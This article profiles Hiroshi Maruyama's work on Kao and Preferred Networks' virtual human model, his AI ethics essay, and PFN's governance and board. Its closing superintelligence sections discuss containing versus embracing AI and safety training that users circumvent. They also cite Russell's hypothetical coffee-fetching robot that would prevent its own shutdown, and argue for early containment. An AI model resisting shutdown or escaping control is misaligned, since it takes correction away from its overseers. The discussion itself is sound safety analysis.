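Maruyama became an Executive Fellow at Kao, a Japanese maker of household and personal care products, on November 16, 2020, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN Fellow Hiroshi Maruyama Appointed Kao Executive Fellow*. He kept his title at Preferred Networks. The company gives 2024 as the end of the secondment, but Maruyama still lists Kao among his affiliations in slides dated March 4, 2025. He may have kept some connection to Kao, or the listing may be out of date.

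By February 2022 he was also a project professor at the University of Tokyo's Research into Artifacts, Center for Engineering, and by mid-2025 he was describing himself as a senior research fellow of the university.

Kao and Preferred Networks (PFN) were building a statistical model of the human body. PFN's *Kao and PFN Co-Develop Virtual Human Body Generative Model* (2022) announced a prototype covering more than 1,600 attributes, from blood tests and sleep to personality and body odor. The model can estimate visceral fat, for instance, from an ordinary health check, whereas measuring it normally requires a CT scan. Kao began selling access to the model in February 2023.

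Maruyama compares the model to an image generator, except that it learns which measurements tend to occur together instead of which pixels do. The user enters known values, x₁ to xₙ, and the model returns a probability distribution P(y | x₁, …, xₙ) for an unknown value y, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Maruyama co-authored *Virtual Human Generative Model* (Oono, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2023). No single study had measured everything in a large number of people, so the researchers trained the model on four combined datasets with 2,110 attributes between them.

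| Data | People or records | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Health checks and insurance claims | 1,121,227 | 257 |
| Kao's own study of adults | 897 | 1,840 |
| A study of metabolic syndrome | 10,483 | 61 |
| Twelve trials of green tea and coffee compounds | 1,584 | 162 |

Kao's study supplied most of the variety in the data, covering blood, urine, saliva, skin, gut bacteria, memory and movement. Hibi, Katada and colleagues published its protocol in *Assessment of Multidimensional Health Care Parameters Among Adults in Japan*.

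During training, the program hides 99% of the inputs at random and the model estimates the hidden values. The penalty for each is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true value. For a person who doesn't smoke, the penalty is 0.22 if the model put 80% on "non-smoker" and 2.3 if it put 10%. The program hides a different selection on each pass, which prepares the model for users who know only 10 or 20 things about themselves.

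Hiding the values during training was essential. When Oono and colleagues instead trained one version to reproduce visible values, its error was 0.1551, the same as for a method that fills in typical values regardless of the person. Training with hidden values reduced the error to 0.1347.

| Method | Categories | Real-valued measurements | All attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical values for everyone | 0.283 | 0.170 | 0.155 |
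| A separate decision-tree model (XGBoost) for each attribute | 0.213 | 0.154 | 0.143 |
| Virtual human model, autoencoder version | 0.198 | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Virtual human model, transformer version | 0.189 | 0.143 | 0.132 |

The error figure is the share of wrong answers for categories, and the typical error as a share of the range in the test data for measurements. The best version, which uses the type of network behind language models, has an overall error about 15% below that of using typical values and 7% below that of 2,110 separate models. The improvement is modest. Many attributes have little to do with one another, so knowing a few often reveals little about the rest.

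The Kao study is the weakest point. About 80% of the attributes (1,679) appear in no other dataset, and after the researchers set aside records for checking, the model had only 697 people to learn them from. The program made 18,000 training records by drawing repeatedly from the same 697 people. The final test for these attributes used 100 people. For attributes such as body odor, the million health checks make the model look better founded than it is.

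Combining the datasets helped in some cases but not others. Using 18 attributes common to all four datasets, Oono and colleagues trained the transformer version on three and tested it on the Kao study. Its error was 0.1228, lower than the 0.1268 of a model trained on the Kao study. On the health-check data, however, a model trained on the Kao study alone did better than one trained on three datasets combined. This is relevant to Maruyama's second limit, since users of the service may differ from everyone in the training data.

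Users can also ask "what if" questions, such as what their other values would be if they weighed two kilograms less. A mobile phone company used the model in a walking app that tells people with back pain how far similar people without it walk. The company was perhaps NTT Docomo, which agreed with Kao (2022) to use the model in a health service. The comparison may encourage someone to walk more, but it can't show that curing their back pain would make them do so, because the model captures only which values occur together. The model also can't forecast anyone's health, because its training data don't follow the same people over time. Entering a higher age produces an estimate for somebody who is that age today.

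The service gave Maruyama a chance to apply machine learning engineering to a product. In a 2023 paper with Kotatsu Bito and others, based on a talk at MLSE's summer camp, Maruyama explains that existing quality guidelines assumed a model with one purpose. The service's model accepts any combination of inputs and outputs, and there are far too many combinations to test them all. The team therefore tested a selection that resembled likely uses and kept it secret from the model's developers, who might otherwise have tuned the model to pass.

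To deal with retraining, Kao issued a new model almost every month but kept each one available for at least six months, unchanged except for minor bug fixes. A company's app would get the same answer to the same question until the company chose to move to a newer version.

The team also checked whether the model might reveal real people's records. They generated 1,000 artificial people, picked the five most unusual and measured how close each came to a real record. All five were farther away than average, which is reassuring, but they acknowledge that they hadn't examined small groups of unusual people and that distance may be a poor measure of privacy. The service doesn't keep what users enter, and its terms forbid basing medical treatment on its output alone.

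Maruyama tried the model on himself. He scanned and uploaded four sets of blood test results, taken about three months apart, and compared 19 items with the averages for men of his age. The model returned a list of disease risks, some of which were new to him. He had this kind of use in mind because each result may fall within the normal range, and a person looking at them one by one can easily miss what the combination means. He reported no medical follow-up, so the trial can't show whether the new risks were real.

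## AI ethics, governance and the Preferred Networks board, 2017–2026

In 2017, while he was PFN's chief strategy officer, Maruyama belonged to the I-7, a group of innovators that Italy brought together around its G7 presidency. His profile on the Italian government's digital team site, last updated on September 19 of that year, lists the social implications of machine learning among his research interests.

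Maruyama's part in Japanese policymaking is less clear. PFN has seats on several government committees, but the members who can be identified are his colleagues. Daisuke Okanohara lists his own membership of the study group on the government's AI guidelines for business in *生成AIの進化と未来* (岡野原, 2026). Kenta Oono, who leads AI governance at PFN, sits on a Digital Agency working group on data security. Maruyama did his best-documented work on AI ethics through research societies and his own writing.

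### Three duties for AI researchers

Maruyama first published his essay on what AI researchers should do on a CNET Japan blog. He cites an *Economist* article of December 18, 2019, about pessimism over technology, but doesn't mention a symposium at which he spoke on January 9, 2020, so he probably wrote the essay between those dates. He thought researchers could not answer such pessimism by saying that every technology has a dark side and is not itself to blame. He said they had a duty to describe the technology correctly, to fear the right things and to look at what they would rather not see.

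AI is hard to describe correctly, first because the word has three meanings. To researchers, it is a field that tries to understand intelligence by building machines that imitate it. To companies, it is a label that makes an air conditioner or a microwave oven sound better, although nobody calls a product "physics" because physicists worked out the principles behind it. In talk of machines ruling the world, it means an imaginary machine with general intelligence.

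Maruyama's example came from his former employer. Customers disappointed by IBM's Watson health products complained that they weren't "real AI". He wanted researchers to say "machine learning" or "optimization" instead. He had heard the excuse that customers don't understand those terms, and replied that saying "AI" only makes them feel they understand. Researchers who benefit from that misunderstanding when they sell products or apply for grants should stop. (PFN now sells its office software under the brand PreferredAI.)

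He dismissed some popular worries about AI. In response to the trolley problem, in which a machine must choose whom to run over, he wrote that a good engineer would keep the vehicle out of that situation. He treated job losses as part of the long history of automation, along with ticket gates and washing machines. Robots that learn a job as people do and think for themselves about new situations were, in his view, science fiction and not a real threat at that time.

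Maruyama considered social media combined with machine learning the real threat. He had already argued in 2018 that such systems exploit cognitive biases and endanger democracy. Now he asked what Hitler or Stalin would have done with social media, and cited the historian Susumu Hayashi, who compared the danger to nuclear weapons. He also cited Yuval Noah Harari, who describes a society in which people let machines predict what they want. The more people disclose, the better the predictions become, and the easier people are to steer.

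This argument moves rather quickly from prediction to control, since a company that can predict what someone will buy can't necessarily make that person buy something else. But the essay goes beyond his earlier advice, which left each citizen to guard against bias alone. He wrote that society must not leave technology that interferes with free will unchecked, though he didn't propose a rule. The concern has since spread to language models. Inoue (2026) reports arguments that these models should not replace the fair and transparent procedures people need to reconcile competing interests.

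### Fairness, explanation and safety

The third duty is to face questions that people have so far been able to leave vague. Fairness was the topical example, as the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, MLSE and a third research group had just issued a joint statement on it. The organizers' report, Arisa Ema's *機械学習と公平性に関するシンポジウム* (2020), dates the statement to December 9, 2019. Maruyama's essay gives October 10 in the text and December 10 in the references, so October is presumably a slip.

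The groups declared that machine learning is only a tool to assist human decisions, and that they were researching how it could contribute to fairness. Maruyama explained how the statement came about at the January symposium, which drew more than 300 people, many of them from companies.

In hiring, he contrasts a fair process, which ignores sex, with a fair outcome, in which women's share of hires doesn't differ significantly from their share of applicants. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for 20 jobs. The company requires five years of unbroken employment and draws lots among everyone who qualifies.

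| | Men | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Meet the requirement | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Hired, on average | 15 | 5 | 25% |

The process ignores sex, and every qualified person has a 50% chance of being hired. However, women make up 40% of applicants and only 25% of those hired. To hire eight women and twelve men, the company would have to give qualified women an 80% chance and qualified men a 40% chance, and would no longer be ignoring sex. It could also drop the requirement if the job doesn't need it.

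The outcome test also has a problem, because its result depends on the company's size. Hiring at random from all 100 applicants would produce a gap at least this wide about 20% of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant. A company ten times the size with the same rule and the same proportions would fail the test. Maruyama doesn't choose between the two definitions. He argues that a developer who wants a fair model has to specify what fairness means, while a manager can keep using the word without deciding.

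He applies the same reasoning to explanation. A computer given the same input, training data, settings and random starting values will repeat a deep learning model's calculation bit for bit. This gives a complete record of how the model produced its output, but no one can follow it, and people complain that nobody can explain the output. An explanation has to be understandable, which depends on the listener, so researchers must find out how much people can take in.

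His last example is a self-driving car. If safety comes before everything else, the car will never move, so its designer must quantify the trade-off between safety and other goals.

Suppose a 10-kilometer trip at v kilometers per hour takes 600/v minutes. The chance of a serious accident grows with the square of the speed and reaches one in a million at 60 km/h. If the designer treats one accident as equal to w minutes of delay, the car should minimize

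600/v + w × (v/60)² / 1,000,000.

The best speed is 60 km/h when w is 5 million minutes (about nine and a half years), 30 km/h when w is 40 million, and 15 km/h when w is 320 million. It falls toward zero as w grows without limit.

Maruyama thinks society wrongly believes that a moving car can be completely safe. Speed limits already imply some value of w, but nobody has to state it. He says "we" must make such decisions, but doesn't specify whether he means engineers, companies or parliament.

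### The same phrases in PFN's policy

PFN later adopted the three duties as company principles. The headings in its *AI Governance* are English versions of the essay's phrases, which the Japanese policy uses word for word.

| Phrase in the essay and the policy | PFN's English heading | What PFN promises |
|---|---|---|
| 正しく伝える | Communicate right | To make clear what a technology can and cannot do |
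| 適切に怖がる | Fear right | To consider every risk it can imagine and discuss risks with society |
| 見たくないものを、見る | See what we don't want to | To respond sincerely to inconvenient discoveries |

The policy has no named author. The Japanese text appears in slides that Masaaki Fukuda (福田昌昭), a PFN vice president, presented in November 2024, almost five years after the essay. Maruyama isn't credited in the slides either. But three identical phrases in the same order are unlikely to be a coincidence, so he probably wrote the principles or someone at PFN took them from him. The principles also refer to "technology" and never to "AI", which is consistent with the essay's argument.

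PFN doesn't fully live up to the first principle. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), part of a G7 scheme for developers of advanced AI, the company states that it doesn't disclose test results unless a contract requires it. Its answers on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, are hard to reconcile. PFN writes in one answer that it is still considering such tests for its language models, and in others that it conducts them "as necessary".

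### How risk reports reach the board

PFN strengthened its AI governance because of its language models. Oono (大野, 2025), in *Preferred Networksにおける大規模言語モデル開発と活用でのAI安全性の考え方*, explains that a risk review at the release of a model showed the need for this. He gives several examples of quality control for older kinds of machine learning, including the virtual human model, with a figure adapted from Maruyama's slides. PFN was still looking for suitable methods for language models.

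Oono's *Preferred NetworksのAIガバナンスへの取り組み* (2025) describes how the company reviews a project. A risk assessment committee reviews the project and asks the AI governance team to assess the risks specific to AI. After the governance team reports back, the project members receive instructions on what to fix. They also write a development policy that lists which items in PFN's quality guidelines they will meet and gives the reasons for their choices.

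A risk and compliance committee, chaired by the CEO, oversees this work and reports risks to the board, which sends back instructions. Having the CEO as chair gives the committee authority over the business divisions, but the CEO is also responsible for releasing products, so the committee's reports could be softened before they reach the board. PFN therefore also has an internal audit function, separate from the business divisions and the risk assessment committee, and an audit and supervisory committee made up of directors.

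The audit and supervisory committee existed before Maruyama joined it. Oono included it in his chart in March 2025. Fukuda (福田, 2025) showed the communications ministry the same structure in *生成AI技術を用いた製品のセキュリティ・リスク評価・ガバナンス体制* in November, two months after Maruyama's appointment.

### The seat on the board

Some earlier slides describe Maruyama as a PFN director, but he wasn't one just after the 2018 reorganization. Preferred Networks (2025) did not list him as a director on July 17, 2025, and he called himself a senior adviser in a lecture around that time. By September 30, the company listed him as a director and chair of the committee. He could have served on the board for a time between 2018 and 2025, but "director" in the slides is more likely a mistake or a loose translation.

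Under Japan's Companies Act, the committee audits the directors' work, and members it selects can demand reports from directors and employees and inspect the company's business and property at any time. Members must report misconduct to the board. Any member can demand that a director stop an illegal act that threatens the company with serious harm. Shareholders elect the members separately from other directors and need a two-thirds vote to dismiss them. The chair has no legal powers beyond those of the other members.

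None of this lets Maruyama block a lawful product just because he considers it unwise. He would need the board's support, and he has only one of its six votes. However, the committee's four members make up a majority of the board, so together they could outvote the company's two founders.

The other three members are outside directors. Preferred Networks describes Kaname Masuda as a lawyer, Shinichi Koizumi as a former executive of the materials maker Toray, and Hiroyuki Morikawa as an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo. Maruyama knows more than they do about how trained models fail, and about PFN. But he spent nine years working for the company whose management he now audits, and helped set its strategy for two of them. He is still a PFN Fellow, but the title is presumably honorary now, because the law bars committee members from being employees.

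On November 26, 2025, soon after Maruyama joined the board, co-founder Toru Nishikawa moved from CEO to chairman and Okanohara became CEO (Preferred Networks, *Notice Regarding Title Changes*, 2025). Better governance was one of the stated aims. In July 2026, Preferred Networks (2026) listed the same six directors, with Maruyama still chairing the committee.

PFN has since moved further into sensitive work. Preferred Networks' *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026) announced a capital and business alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a major defense contractor. The companies signed the agreement on August 31, 2026, after a step in June concerning social infrastructure and national security. Secrecy in defense work can leave outsiders with little to examine, so a committee that can inspect the company from inside becomes more important.

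### Superintelligence

Before his appointment to the board, Maruyama gave talks in 2025 on superintelligence, meaning machines that surpass people in every kind of thinking. He gave one on March 4 at an online symposium that the Japan Federation of Engineering Societies (日本工学会, 2025) organized for World Engineering Day. His title slide listed EARTHBRAIN, which makes digital systems for construction sites, among his affiliations but didn't give his role there.

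Five years earlier he had dismissed self-thinking machines as science fiction, but now he asked whether humans would stop being special once such machines existed. He offered two responses. To "contain" the machines means restricting them so that they can't threaten people, as Asimov's laws of robotics and the EU's AI regulation are meant to do. He doubted that anyone could write rules without gaps or get everyone to follow them. To "embrace" the machines means merging with them so that civilization as a whole reaches a higher level. People might then lose their individual identity and much of what makes them human, and might have to rethink basic human rights.

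He didn't choose, but a backup slide suggests some sympathy for embracing. It cites John Dower's *Embracing Defeat*, a history of Japan after August 1945, when the country took up the values of its former enemies. Maruyama had earlier used postwar Japan as his example of a system that recovers with a new purpose. The comparison is reassuring mainly because the occupiers were human, wanted Japan to recover and mostly went home in 1952, but nobody can count on a superintelligence to act the same way.

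In his mid-2025 lecture he was more specific about the risks, going through 18 open problems in the alignment and safety of language models from a survey by Usman Anwar and colleagues. Alignment here means keeping a model's output in line with its users' intentions and ethical values. The problems include safety training that users can get around and designers whose intentions may not reflect society's values. Another is the danger of giving a language model a goal and letting it act on its own. Such a system is fairly close to the machine he had called science fiction.

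He described a range of options for regulation, from laws with penalties, through voluntary guidelines and industry self-regulation, to company policies and private contracts, but did not rank them. He also wanted superintelligence to do more than imitate people, by searching for new materials, medicines and scientific laws, where human intuition is weak. He noted that professional Go players had made little progress for years, then improved sharply after the program AlphaGo appeared. But AlphaGo only played Go, so players could learn from it without any risk of losing control of it.

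In his most provocative remark, in the March slides, he asked why the people who worry about losing control of AI are so often white men, and answered that it is an "agenda of the strong". He probably borrowed the phrase, which is in quotation marks above a link to the publications of Ryuichi Maruyama, a different person who writes about AI. He seems to mean that the people who fear losing control are those used to having it, while others already live under systems they don't control. He then asked how superintelligence would look to someone who isn't strong.

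This has some merit as a point about priorities. Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that talk of AI as a savior or existential threat neglects the question of who is responsible, though they also take long-term risks seriously. But whether a worry is justified doesn't depend on who raises it. People in Japan also study the subject, including Yusuke Hayashi and Hiroshi Yamakawa, who wrote a paper on superintelligence and ethics.

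The best reply doesn't depend on who is afraid, and it starts from an example in Maruyama's own lecture. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot sent out for coffee that goes to Starbucks and kills the other customers in the queue, because nobody told it not to. Instructions always leave something out, and a more capable machine can do more damage as a result. The robot also can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

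The pseudonymous writer bioshok3 (2024), in *AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景*, adds that an early failure to control advanced AI could make it impossible to correct course later. This matters for Maruyama's choice because a society can contain its machines first and still embrace them once it understands them better, but it may be unable to go back if it embraces them too early. Since containment might fail for the reasons Maruyama gives, there is a case for starting on it early.

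The weak also have the least protection if control fails. The forum post *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* considers artificial general intelligence from the position of the average person, who has no say in whether a company builds it. From that position, keeping control looks less like an agenda of the strong, as long as the companies aren't the only ones who exercise it.
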